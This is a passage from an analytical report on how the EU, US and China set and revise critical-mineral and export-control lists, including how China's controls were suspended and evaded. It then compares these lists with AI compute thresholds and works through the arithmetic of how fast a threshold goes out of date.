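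There is little public data on what a material is used for and what could replace it, so the Commission asks experts from industry and research to supply or check the figures. It held two rounds of workshops for this in 2022. Some of the people who know most about a material also have a stake in the result. The main safeguard is that the Commission publishes the inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation for magnesium or arsenic.

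### Why the list grew

Of the 34 entries on the 2023 list, 15 come from the 2011 list. That list had 14 entries, but the Commission has since removed indium and split the rare earths into three entries (heavy, light and scandium). Another ten are materials the Commission didn't screen in 2011, such as silicon metal, phosphorus and helium. Seven more fell short in 2011 and qualified later. The last two, copper and nickel, have never reached the cut-offs.

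Wider screening therefore accounts for about half of the list's net growth of 20 entries. Eight of the ten newly screened materials qualified the first time the Commission scored them, which suggests that the 2011 list was too short. Silicon metal, which goes into chips and solar panels, was probably already important in 2011, but the Commission had not screened it.

Higher scores account for at most seven entries, and the change of method in 2017 complicates even those. Until then the Commission had considered only world production. In 2017 it added the EU's own suppliers, began to count only substitutes that were already proven and available, and recalculated economic importance on a scale that gave most materials lower scores. Nickel's score fell from 8.8 to 4.8 and natural graphite's from 7.4 to 2.9. The Commission also lowered the cut-off for economic importance from 5 to 2.8.

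Baryte, a mineral used as a filler in rubber and paint, joined the list in the 2017 revision. In 2011 it had failed to qualify with scores of 1.7 for supply risk and 3.7 for economic importance, but in 2023 it qualified with lower scores of 1.3 and 3.5. Vanadium also joined in 2017, when its supply-risk score doubled from 0.8 to 1.6, though some of that increase may come from the new method. Lithium and bauxite, which qualified in 2020, and feldspar and manganese, which qualified in 2023, are the clearest cases of a real rise in scores because the method stayed the same.

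The Commission has also removed materials more readily than the United States has. Chromium and magnesite were on the 2014 list only. Tantalum and helium were each left off one list and restored on the next. The Commission removed indium in 2023, mostly because of better data. In 2020 it had scored indium's supply risk at 1.8, using world production alone. The score fell to 0.6 when it included the EU's own suppliers, because the EU produces more indium than it uses. Most of the world's indium goes into a coating for flat screens, which no EU company manufactures.

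In one case the Commission delayed removing a material, much as Nassar and colleagues later suggested for the US list. Coking coal scored 2.3 for economic importance in 2017, below the new cut-off. The Commission kept it on the list as a precaution and said it would remove coking coal if the score fell short again. In 2020 it scored 3.0 and stayed on the list.

### Copper and nickel

The EU's list includes copper and nickel, although both scored below the supply-risk cut-off in 2023. Nickel scored 0.5 and copper scored 0.1, a tenth of the cut-off, so copper would not have qualified under any plausible adjustment. Chile, the largest producer, mines only 28% of the world's copper, the EU gets more of its ore from Poland than from any other country, and recycling covers 55% of demand.

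Some materials entered the critical list through the strategic list. Recital 5 of the Commission's proposal for the Act, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)160*, states that the critical list should contain all strategic raw materials, as well as every material that reaches both cut-offs. A material that the Commission and the legislators call strategic therefore becomes critical automatically, even if it misses a cut-off. This overrides the cut-offs for a whole category, whereas the American override applies to one mineral at a time.

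There is a good case for treating the two metals as exceptions, because the scores describe the past while the strategic list is meant to reflect future demand. Grohol and Veeh note that all the strategic technologies need copper for electrification and that it is hard to replace in electrical uses. For nickel, they add that the supply-risk score shows where mines and refineries are but not who owns them or who has contracted to buy the output. A few companies could therefore control the supply from many countries while the score stayed low.

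The drawback is that "critical" now has two meanings. It means that the EU's supply is at risk for 32 of the entries, and that the EU expects to need a lot of the material for the other two, copper and nickel. The Act also narrowed the entry for nickel, but not the one for copper. The assessment refers to nickel in general, but Annex II of the Act, as reproduced in the European Union's *Critical raw materials* (2024), lists only "nickel — battery grade".

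### Aluminium

Aluminium was not among the 16 strategic raw materials in the Commission's proposal of March 2023. *Critical raw materials*, a news release from the Dutch statistics office CBS, reports that governments added it later, at the European level. It became the 17th strategic material in the final Act. European Aluminium, the industry's trade association, had campaigned for its inclusion.

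Whether aluminium's scores justify listing it depends on the stage of production. Bauxite, the ore, scored 1.2 for supply risk because the EU gets 63% of it from Guinea, while the processing stage scored 0.5. Up to 2020 the Commission had scored bauxite and aluminium separately, and only bauxite had qualified. In 2023 it merged them for consistency. Its method gives the whole material the score of its riskier stage, so the metal now qualified because of its ore. The legislators then listed it as "bauxite/alumina/aluminium", which covers every stage from mine to smelter.

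The Commission did the opposite with titanium. About 80% of titanium goes into white pigment, and titanium in all its forms scored only 0.5 for supply risk. The Commission therefore assessed titanium metal, which aircraft makers need, separately, and it scored 1.6. Both decisions are reasonable, but neither follows from the formula. Whoever defines what counts as one material partly controls which materials qualify, even if the method and cut-offs stay the same.

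Industry's influence on the choice of copper and nickel is harder to judge. Both metals were in the Commission's own proposal. The Commission has published the strategic list but not the assessment behind it, so outsiders can't check whether either metal scored higher than a material the Commission left out.

### What the Court of Auditors found

The missing assessment is one of the main criticisms in the European Court of Auditors' *Critical raw materials for the energy transition* (2026). The auditors consider both lists useful for setting priorities and call the method for the critical list robust and transparent, but they conclude that the strategic list has no properly established method. The Act names the criteria for choosing strategic materials, such as their relevance to strategic technologies and the expected growth in demand, but does not specify how much weight each should get.

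They also found that the demand projections do not separate the raw materials that EU factories will need from those that arrive inside imported components. If the EU imports finished batteries, for example, it needs less lithium than its battery use suggests. The projections also leave out demand from electricity grids and from some renewable technologies, including hydropower and geothermal energy.

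Trade data are a problem for both lists. Some of the customs codes used to record goods are too broad to identify a single material. Nine of the 15 rare earths have no code of their own, and for four critical materials the codes don't cover either the extraction or the processing stage. Grohol and Veeh also report that confidential trade figures have hidden large cobalt imports from the Democratic Republic of the Congo since 2015, so they scored cobalt ore on world production alone. Recycling data are also limited. The Commission had only global figures for 15 of the 45 materials that the auditors checked.

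Most of the data behind the 2023 assessment cover 2016 to 2020, so the scores lag behind changes in supply. Tungsten's supply-risk score fell from 1.6 to 1.2 in 2023 because China had lifted its export quotas in 2015. The current scores cannot reflect the export licences that China began requiring for seven rare earths in April 2025. By early September, a sample of 22 European companies had received only 19 of the 141 licences they had applied for.

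The auditors compared the EU's list with those of Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Indium is on all six and tellurium on five, but neither is on the EU's, even though both matter for renewable energy. The EU may still be right, because a country with a large producer of a metal has less reason to worry about its supply, and the EU produces more indium than it uses. But the EU removed indium using the kind of data the auditors consider unreliable.

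The auditors also criticized the Act's non-binding targets for 2030. The EU should extract 10% of the strategic raw materials it uses, process 40% and recycle 25%, and it should get no more than 65% of any one of them from a single outside country. The auditors found no justification for these numbers in the Act, its impact assessment or any other Commission document, public or internal. By their estimate, the EU could already extract about 8% when it set the 10% target. If nobody records why a target or a compute threshold was set at a particular number, later officials cannot check whether the reasons still hold, and they have little to go on when they revise it.

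The auditors asked the Commission to improve the trade data, the method for the strategic list and the demand projections by 2027.

### From the list to the projects

A place on the strategic list only allows a company to apply for strategic status, and the Commission decides which projects get it. Its first call, in May 2024, drew 170 applications, from which the Commission selected 61 projects inside the EU and 14 outside. An industry already on the list therefore has good reason to focus on this later decision, where officials have more discretion.

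The European Court of Auditors examined 19 of the successful applications. The Act requires a project to contribute meaningfully to the EU's supply by 2030, but six of the 19 expected to reach full production only after that year, one of them in 2039. Seven had no agreement with a buyer. For the four of these outside the EU, the Commission's expert evaluators warned that the lack of a European buyer was a serious risk but still assessed the projects positively. One company filed for bankruptcy after its project was selected. These findings show that the selection is less strict than the formulas that decide most of the critical list, though they don't show that lobbying affected the choices.

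A material's supply risk also doesn't determine whether its mines can become strategic projects. Niobium has a supply-risk score of 4.4, one of the highest on the list, and Brazil produces about nine-tenths of the world's supply. But niobium is classed as critical and not strategic, so a niobium mine cannot become a strategic project, while a copper mine can, even though copper's score is 0.1. The auditors recommended that the Commission consider opening the status to more critical materials when it evaluates the Act in 2029.

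### The review due in May 2027

The European Union's Critical Raw Materials Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1252*, governs the list of strategic raw materials in Article 3 and the list of critical raw materials in Article 4. The European Commission must review both lists by 24 May 2027 and every three years after that. It updates them by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

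The Commission can change the lists this way but not the cut-offs. The Act itself fixes 2.8 and 1.0, along with the formulas, so changing them takes new legislation. Nobody can therefore persuade the Commission to lower a cut-off for a favoured material during a review. The Commission also cannot repeat what it did in 2017, when it changed the formulas and the cut-off together. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act.

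New legislation is slow but possible. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) proposed amending the Act in December 2025, only a year and a half after it took effect.

The lists of 2011 to 2023 came out every three years. The Act restarted the three-year cycle in 2024, so the next review will come four years after the last assessment, and by then the newest data behind the current list will be more than six years old. The Commission has also fallen behind on the Act's requirement for at least four calls for strategic projects a year from 2025, launching only one that year.

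As part of the preparatory work, the Commission was due to publish in November 2026 projections of how much of each critical material the EU will use in 2030, 2040 and 2050. These could give the strategic list a firmer basis if they fix the gaps that the auditors found. By May 2027, the Commission and the member states must also test how well the supply of each strategic material would withstand a disruption. The review is due the same month, so the results of these first stress tests may come too late to affect it. The better trade data may also come too late, since the auditors' deadline for it is the end of 2027.

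## How China changes its strategic minerals and export-control lists

China's strategic minerals catalogue covers minerals the country wants to find, mine and stockpile at home, and it changes over years. Its export-control list covers goods that need a licence to leave the country, and the Ministry of Commerce can change it at short notice. The two lists overlap only in part. Gallium and germanium were the first minerals covered by the recent series of export controls, which began in 2023, but neither was among the 24 strategic minerals in the national plan for 2016 to 2020.

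### The strategic minerals catalogue

The 24 minerals in that plan were six fuels (oil, natural gas, shale gas, coalbed methane, coal and uranium), 14 metals (iron, chromium, copper, aluminium, gold, nickel, tungsten, tin, molybdenum, antimony, cobalt, lithium, rare earths and zirconium) and four other minerals (phosphorus, potash, graphite and fluorite). Ministries drafted the plan, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approved it.

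The Chinese catalogue is broader than the American and European lists, which start from the risk of losing supply. It includes minerals that China mostly imports, such as oil, iron ore, copper and cobalt, as well as minerals that other countries buy from China, the world's largest producer of tungsten, antimony, graphite and rare earths. The plan justified the choice in general terms, citing economic security, defence and new industries. It gave no scores or cut-off, so a Chinese mining company could not rerun the calculation as the American copper industry did.

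The catalogue now has a firmer legal basis. Global Times' *China unveils rules on implementation of Mineral Resources Law* (2026) reports that China's legislature revised the Mineral Resources Law in November 2024 and that the revision took effect on 1 July 2025. Detailed regulations followed on 15 June 2026. An official of the Ministry of Natural Resources, cited in the Chinese newspaper report *矿产资源法实施条例正式施行 “圈而不探”等将被遏制* (梁, 2026), explained that the regulations create a formal system for the strategic catalogue. Officials are to consider factors such as how scarce a mineral is and how much of it China imports, and the State Council makes the final decision. These factors resemble the ones the EU uses, though naming factors is much less transparent than publishing scores that outsiders can check.

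Listing a mineral in the catalogue brings both support and restrictions. According to the IEA's summary, *Regulations on the Implementation of the Mineral Resources Law* (2026), the regulations ask ministries to coordinate their finance, land, industry and trade policies in support of strategic minerals. Officials should prefer to award rights to medium-sized or large deposits of scarce strategic minerals by tender, so that the highest bidder does not automatically win. But the state can cap total output of certain strategic minerals and limit which companies may mine them. The government of a province with a large deposit might therefore want the exploration money that comes with listing but object to a cap on output.

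Outsiders cannot easily see how far provinces and mining companies can influence the choice. The best recent evidence comes from a different list, the general Mineral Resources Catalogue, which the government published in October 2026 and which covers every mineral under the mining law, strategic or not. 王 (2026) reports in *174个矿种、119个亚矿种！《矿产资源目录》发布*, for China National Radio, that the Ministry of Natural Resources started the revision in August 2024 by evaluating the old list, which dated from 1994. The ministry then sought opinions widely, settled the text with the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, and sent it to the State Council for approval.

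The revision took more than two years and left the total unchanged at 174 minerals, because the ministry added nine and merged 15 others into six. The number of subtypes rose from 84 to 119. The ministry deleted nothing (王, 2026, *我国优化调整矿产资源目录*, Xinhua).

Between 1994 and 2026 the State Council recognised six new minerals, including shale gas and high-purity quartz, without waiting for a full revision of the catalogue. The ministry is now writing standards for future applications. This gives a company or province with a new kind of deposit a way to get it recognised. Neither report identifies who commented on the catalogue or what they asked for. Lobbying may be as common in Beijing as in Washington, but outsiders can at least judge the American lobbying, because the USGS explained why it rejected the comments on its 2021 draft.

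### The export-control list

The Ministry of Commerce sets the export-control list, usually through joint announcements with the customs agency. It does so under the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers "dual-use items", meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Each announcement describes the controlled products, often specifying their form and purity. Exporters must then apply for a licence and tell the ministry who will use the product and for what. The ministry does not use a score or cut-off to decide which minerals go on the list.

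| Announced | Materials | In force | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Gallium, germanium | 1 August 2023 | 29 days |
| 20 October 2023 | Certain types of graphite | 1 December 2023 | 42 days |
| 15 August 2024 | Antimony, superhard materials | 15 September 2024 | 31 days |
| 3 December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials: near-total ban on sales to the United States | Same day | None |
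| 4 February 2025 | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum, indium | Same day | None |
| 4 April 2025 | Seven rare earths and magnets containing them | Same day | None |
| 9 October 2025 | Five more rare earths, rare-earth equipment, lithium batteries, graphite anodes, more superhard materials | Due 8 November 2025 | 30 days |
| 9 October 2025 | Foreign-made goods with at least 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content by value | Due 1 December 2025 | 53 days |

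The notice period disappeared as relations with the United States worsened. The ministry gave about a month's notice or more for each of the first three measures and none for the next three. The December 2024 ban came a day after Washington tightened its controls on chips. The ministry listed tungsten and four other metals on the day new American tariffs took effect, and the seven rare earths two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

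A month's notice lets exporters ship what they have already sold and lets foreign buyers stockpile. A ministry that wants to pressure those buyers has a reason not to give it. The ministry could also have an innocent reason, because stockpiling would weaken a control meant to keep a material from foreign armies. One therefore cannot infer the ministry's purpose from the length of the notice period alone.

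The December 2024 ban was also the first of these measures to single out one country. 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026) reprints the text. The first clause forbids exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second clause, the ministry will in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and will check the users of graphite more strictly. People and companies in any country are legally liable if they pass the Chinese goods on to American buyers.

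### The 0.1% rule

In October 2025 the ministry tried to control goods made outside China. The seller of a listed foreign-made product would have needed a Chinese licence to export it to a third country if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value:

value of controlled Chinese materials / value of the product ≥ 0.001

A listed component worth $2,000 would have reached the limit with $2 of such material. The United States has long had a similar rule for American content, though its limit is usually 25%, or 10% for some destinations. Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) describes the Chinese rule as covering products with "even traces" of certain rare earths.

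The announcement also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, regardless of what they contained. The ministry planned to refuse most applications involving foreign military users. It would decide case by case on rare earths for the most advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses.

Measuring content by value makes such a limit unstable. Suppose the $2,000 component contains $1.20 of controlled material, or 0.06%. If the price of that material doubles while the component sells for the same price, the share rises to 0.12% and the seller needs a licence for a product that hasn't changed. Export controls tend to raise prices outside China, so the controls themselves could have brought more products under the rule. A limit by weight would not have this problem, although it would treat a gram of cheap cerium like a gram of costly terbium.

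A manufacturer would also have had to find out what its suppliers' suppliers put into each part and what that was worth. Many could not have done so in the 53 days before the rule was due to start. A low limit is hard to avoid by trimming the content, but it also covers many sellers who pose no military risk, and officials must still read their applications.

### The suspension and what happened in November 2026

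The 0.1% rule never took effect. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Chinese goods, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October 2025. On 7 November the ministry and the customs agency suspended all six announcements of 9 October until 10 November 2026. Four of the six were due to take effect the next day. The suspension notice (商务部、海关总署, 2025) is one sentence long and gives no reason. On 9 November, in another one-sentence notice, the ministry also suspended the second clause of the American ban until 27 November 2026.

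The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the suspension left the legal framework intact, and advised companies to keep tracing the Chinese content in their supply chains in case the controls came back.

On 23 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the first official announcement that the truce would run for two more months. Markets had expected six months or a year, according to *美中稀土貿易休戰僅延長兩月 供應鏈長期不確定性浮現* (2026) by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. The Chinese ministry confirmed the extension only on 9 November, a day before the suspension was due to end. Its short statement gave the new end date, 10 January 2027, and no other details, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports.

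China's ban on exports to the United States followed the same pattern. On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the ban's second clause, which was due to end on 27 November, until 27 January 2027. The first clause, on military users, stays in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The suspension only stops the ministry from refusing American civilian buyers by default. Buyers in every country still need licences under the 2023 and 2024 rules.

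None of this changed the April 2025 controls on seven rare earths, which have applied without a break and have had a large effect on American buyers. 商傳媒's *美中稀土停火協議展延兩個月 美進口量驟降七成五曝斷鏈風險* (2026) reports that US imports of rare-earth compounds and metals from China averaged 19.3 tonnes a month in the 11 months after the truce, down from 76.8 tonnes before it.

China's total rare earth exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, but the year's total of 62,585 tonnes was 12.9% higher than in 2024 and the highest since 2014, according to SunSirs (2026), a Chinese commodity data company. Most of the tonnage consists of cheaper light rare earths, which the April controls don't cover, so total exports can rise even when dysprosium or yttrium is in short supply. Judging whether the controls work therefore requires figures for each material. The European Court of Auditors found that broad customs codes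 often hide these figures.

### Rerouting, false labels and enforcement

China's December 2024 ban on antimony exports to the United States led to the clearest case of evasion. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and each had only one smelter. Both had become leading buyers of Chinese antimony, though neither was in the top ten in 2023.

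Individual shipments cannot be traced in trade figures, and Thailand or Mexico may have produced some of the antimony from non-Chinese ore. But the two countries have almost no mines and little smelting capacity, so they could hardly have supplied this much without Chinese material. American buyers still got about as much antimony, gallium and germanium as before the ban, though they paid more.

Others used false labels. An American trader told Reuters about getting about 200 kilograms of gallium a month from China through shipping companies that relabelled the packages as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent them via another Asian country. A small parcel of gallium is valuable and looks much like other metal, so customs officers are unlikely to find it without a tip-off.

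China's authorities began a campaign against the smuggling of strategic minerals in May 2025. In July they listed the methods they were looking for, including false declarations, hidden cargo and shipment through third countries. From 1 July 2026 anyone can go online or telephone to report unauthorised exports or shipment through third countries (Global Times, *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations*, 2026). Informants who give their names may get a reward, and exporters who report themselves can expect a lighter penalty.

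The ministry said that such systems are normal practice in other countries and that this one would help keep the minerals from illegal uses. The need for informants suggests that licensing and customs checks miss many violations, although the ministry published no estimate of how many.

Unusual trade flows can also be legitimate. In June 2026, Chinese shipments of rare earths and related products to the United States were down 49% from a year earlier and those to Japan were down 43.8%, while shipments to the Netherlands were up 121.4%, according to China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026). This looks a little like the Thai and Mexican pattern, but the Dutch increase is weak evidence of rerouting because Rotterdam is the main port for much of Europe and European factories were also trying to rebuild their supplies.

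### Security or leverage

China says the controls protect national security and meet its obligations to prevent the spread of weapons. These reasons are plausible for many of the materials, because samarium is used in missile guidance, germanium in night-vision equipment and antimony in ammunition. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Global Times that the rules are not a blanket ban and that legitimate trade can continue. Another Chinese researcher, Zhou Mi, argued that clear signals from the ministry help companies anticipate changes in their supply chains.

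Critics regard the list as a means of bargaining, and the timing of additions is good evidence for their view. In June 2026 the ministry restricted exports to ten American companies, including two rare-earth miners. It said it was acting "in response to" an American list of Chinese military companies, according to CNA's *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies* (2026). On 23 July the EU added 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong to its sanctions over Russia's war. The next day the ministry barred dual-use exports to 14 European entities, according to *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026), an analysis by the Shanghai metals information company SMM.

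The SMM analysis calls this a reciprocal countermeasure, and it is difficult to read it any other way when China's list came a day later and had the same number of entries. However, several of the 14 make military equipment, including the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. The ministry seems to have based the timing and size of its list on the EU's decision, and much of its content on military relevance.

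The suspensions support a similar reading. If the only concern were that American buyers might put gallium into weapons, a tariff truce would be no reason to resume selling it to them. But the ministry kept the ban on military users throughout, as a government with a real security concern would. The security case is therefore strongest for that ban, which the ministry has never offered to suspend, and weakest for the October 2025 measures, which it suspended within a month.

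The ministry can also use licences to bargain, without changing the list. In October 2026 its spokesperson, He Yadong, said China was ready to keep making rare-earth licences easier for European buyers to get, and hoped Europe would help Chinese companies with licences in return (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026). A European manufacturer could therefore meet every published condition and still have its supply depend on a dispute over another company's licence.

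### What speed gains and costs

Because the Chinese government revises its lists by announcement, it can respond to an event the next day, correct a mistake just as quickly, and suspend a rule without repealing it. The USGS and the European Commission cannot do this, and their lists can lag years behind events.

A list that is updated slowly also goes out of date sooner when it depends on one that changes quickly. The USGS model, for example, treated existing Chinese restrictions as disruptions that were certain to occur. The final US list came out on 7 November 2025, the day China suspended its October controls. Two days later China suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The USGS could still defend treating the restrictions as certain, because China had suspended the ban for only a year.

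The uncertainty mostly hurts companies that must plan further ahead than the ministry does. A new mine or refinery takes years to build, but the current suspensions last two months. A new refinery outside China may be unable to compete while Chinese supply flows, but could be very profitable if that supply stops. The October article from 商傳媒 describes the supply chain as in a negotiated pause, not under a stable policy, and notes that the extension came just as companies were planning the coming year's budgets.

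The outlet's November article cites a much larger figure, an estimate that full Chinese controls would put almost $6.5 trillion of yearly manufacturing output outside China at risk. This is the value of what factories would produce with the materials, not an expected loss. Unlike a USGS score, it doesn't account for how likely the disruption is.

These surprises also hurt China. Each one gives foreign governments another reason to pay for mines and refineries that would otherwise lose money, which weakens the leverage that the controls provide, though only slowly so far. In the November article, the mining analyst Chris Berry argues that Western countries are building almost from nothing and that the United States isn't ready for any of the coming deadlines. The ministry can therefore remain unpredictable for some years without losing much of this leverage.

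A regulator of AI models would be less able to change its rules suddenly. It could announce a new compute threshold as quickly as the ministry lists a metal, but large training runs take months and developers plan them well in advance. If the threshold were lowered overnight, a run that started below the old threshold could finish above the new one. A regulator also depends on developers to report their own training compute, and they have less reason to report it candidly if they expect the rules to change with the next trade dispute. Of the Chinese measures, those of 2023 are the better model, because the ministry announced when each would take effect and kept to that date.

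## What a compute threshold is for and how fast it goes out of date

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the regulator wants it to catch. Companies spend more on training every year, so the largest models move further above any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it if it is meant to catch only the largest models. Developers also find ways to reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it if it is meant to catch every model with that capability.

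### What the threshold should catch

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) says the American threshold of 10^26 should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems, meaning the most advanced models at the time. The case for following the frontier is that new dangers are likely to appear there first and that regulation then covers only perhaps five to ten very large companies. The EU AI Act leans the same way, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The drawback of following the frontier is that models leave the regulated class without becoming less capable, so a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2023 still can in 2026.

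A regulator who worries about that would rather catch every model above a fixed level of capability. New York's law suggests this aim by defining catastrophic risk by numbers of deaths and dollars of damage, which don't change when a rival releases a better model. But it also calls the models it regulates "frontier" models, so it is unclear which purpose its threshold serves.

Erben and colleagues object that a fixed level of capability may become less dangerous as society builds defences against it. That is plausible, but society would have to build them quickly. According to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the research institute Epoch AI, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, is only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

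A threshold can also be set to cover only as many models as the regulator has the staff to assess. Erben and colleagues suggest aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced. This is the most practical of the purposes, because safety assessments protect people only if someone has time to read them. Cook and Wang made much the same argument about the minerals list. But setting the threshold this way makes it depend on the regulator's budget, so a government could deregulate models simply by cutting staff.

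The harm from misclassifying a model depends on what crossing the threshold requires of its developer. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter, after which closer tests decide what a developer must do. A low threshold then makes sense, because checking a harmless model does less harm than missing a dangerous one. The argument for a low threshold is weaker in the EU, where crossing it brings the full set of duties unless the developer can rebut the presumption.

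Companies also want a number they can plan around. Products built on a model last longer than the model takes to train, and Erben and colleagues point out that some development plans cover several years. This is a good argument for announcing changes early, though it doesn't favour any particular threshold. The argument is weaker for AI than for minerals, since a mine takes far longer to plan and build than a model takes to train.

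### The arithmetic of going out of date

Suppose the compute used for the largest models grows by a factor of g each year. A threshold that starts at T0 and follows the frontier must after t years be

T(t) = T0 × g^t

Now suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by e each year. This is algorithmic efficiency, and a threshold that holds capability constant must be

T(t) = T0 / e^t

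Erben and colleagues cite Epoch AI data showing that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so take g = 4.5. For e, take 3, a common estimate for language models. Starting from the EU's 10^25 FLOP, three years give

10^25 × 4.5^3 ≈ 9.1 × 10^26

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the two rules would produce roughly these numbers today. They differ by a factor of about 2,500. A regulator would have to multiply the current threshold by 91 to follow the frontier, or divide it by 27 to hold capability constant.

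The lower number is also close to the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models of any kind. With e = 3, the threshold for systemic risk would fall to that level by early 2028, and the EU's two classes of model would merge.

The same formulas show how often a regulator needs to review the number. The error reaches a factor of k after

t = ln k / ln g

For k = 2 and g = 4.5, this is 0.46 years, about five and a half months. If a regulator reviewed the threshold every three years, as US and EU law require for the materials lists, it could be wrong by a factor of 91 by the next review.

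A regulator can gain some time by setting the threshold ahead of the frontier. If it sets the threshold at twice the right level, the frontier reaches it after five and a half months and reaches twice the threshold after 11, so the error stays within a factor of two for almost a year. Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year, and suggest that a threshold meant to last six months should allow for a doubling of training compute. With a three-year cycle, even the best-chosen threshold would be about 9.5 times too high at the start and about 9.5 times too low by the end.

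### How certain the growth rates are

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 suggest a similar or somewhat lower g, though they don't measure training compute directly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This spending includes running models for customers, so it could be a poor guide to training compute. Compute also grows faster than spending, because each dollar buys more computation every year.

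Belfield's projection for 2030 implies a rate in the same range. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Belfield considers a run 10,000 times larger possible by 2030. Training compute would then grow about 3.7-fold a year.

Estimates of e are less certain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested it directly by training small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public data sets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

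However, their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large models much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. So 1.9 is probably too low for the frontier, and a single value of e is a simplification at any scale. Better evidence is expensive because someone would have to repeat very large training runs with old methods. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could fund some of these experiments.

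| Yearly factor | What grows or improves at this rate | Change over three years | Time until the error reaches a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Training compute, upper estimate | 125-fold | 5.2 months |
| 4.5 | Training compute, middle estimate | 91-fold | 5.5 months |
| 4 | Training compute, lower estimate; Anthropic's compute spending | 64-fold | 6 months |
| 3 | OpenAI's compute spending; common estimate of efficiency | 27-fold | 7.6 months |
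| 2.5 | Computing power of new AI chips | 16-fold | 9.1 months |
| 1.9 | Efficiency of small models (Patel and Han) | 7-fold | 13 months |

The choice of rate matters less than one might expect. Even at a rate of 2.5, a threshold that had followed the frontier since December 2023 would now be about 1.6 × 10^26. At any of these rates, a threshold left unchanged for three years would fall behind the frontier by a factor of at least seven.

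### How many models are above the line

Erben and colleagues forecast the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their estimates range from 25 to 2,007. This range is of little use to an agency deciding how many people to hire, though it is wide partly because it includes a year of growth as well as uncertainty about each date.

Epoch AI counted actual models through mid-2025. It estimates that 33 publicly disclosed models were above the threshold and that another 22 were probably below it, though it couldn't rule them out. The count is close to the bottom of the forecast range, as one would expect, since it stops at the earliest forecast date.

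The list would be longer under other counting rules. Epoch AI counts a model and its fine-tuned variants as one, so the many versions of Llama 3.1 405B appear once. It also leaves out unannounced models that companies use internally. But it includes three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, because they outperform a rival model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

Only nine of the 33 estimates are high-precision. Eight models have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. For others, it estimated training compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models where both were known. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Nine of the models on the list are above the threshold by less than a factor of two.

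Whether a model is counted as reaching the threshold can depend on an assumption. Inflection-2.5's developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4, just under the threshold. Epoch AI instead estimated 10^25 FLOP, because the model outperformed an earlier one from the same company that had used that much.

A higher threshold would cover far fewer models at first, but the number would grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, roughly doubling every year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a notable model as one that advanced the state of the art, was widely cited or used, was historically significant, or cost over $1 million to develop. A law that applies to every model above a threshold would also cover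 any that meet none of these criteria, so regulators could face a higher count than the projection.

### Whether to raise the threshold to 10^26 or lower it

Erben and colleagues advised the Commission in 2025 to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argued that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a higher one would let the regulator concentrate on models it can assess properly. The Commission has so far kept the threshold at 10^25.

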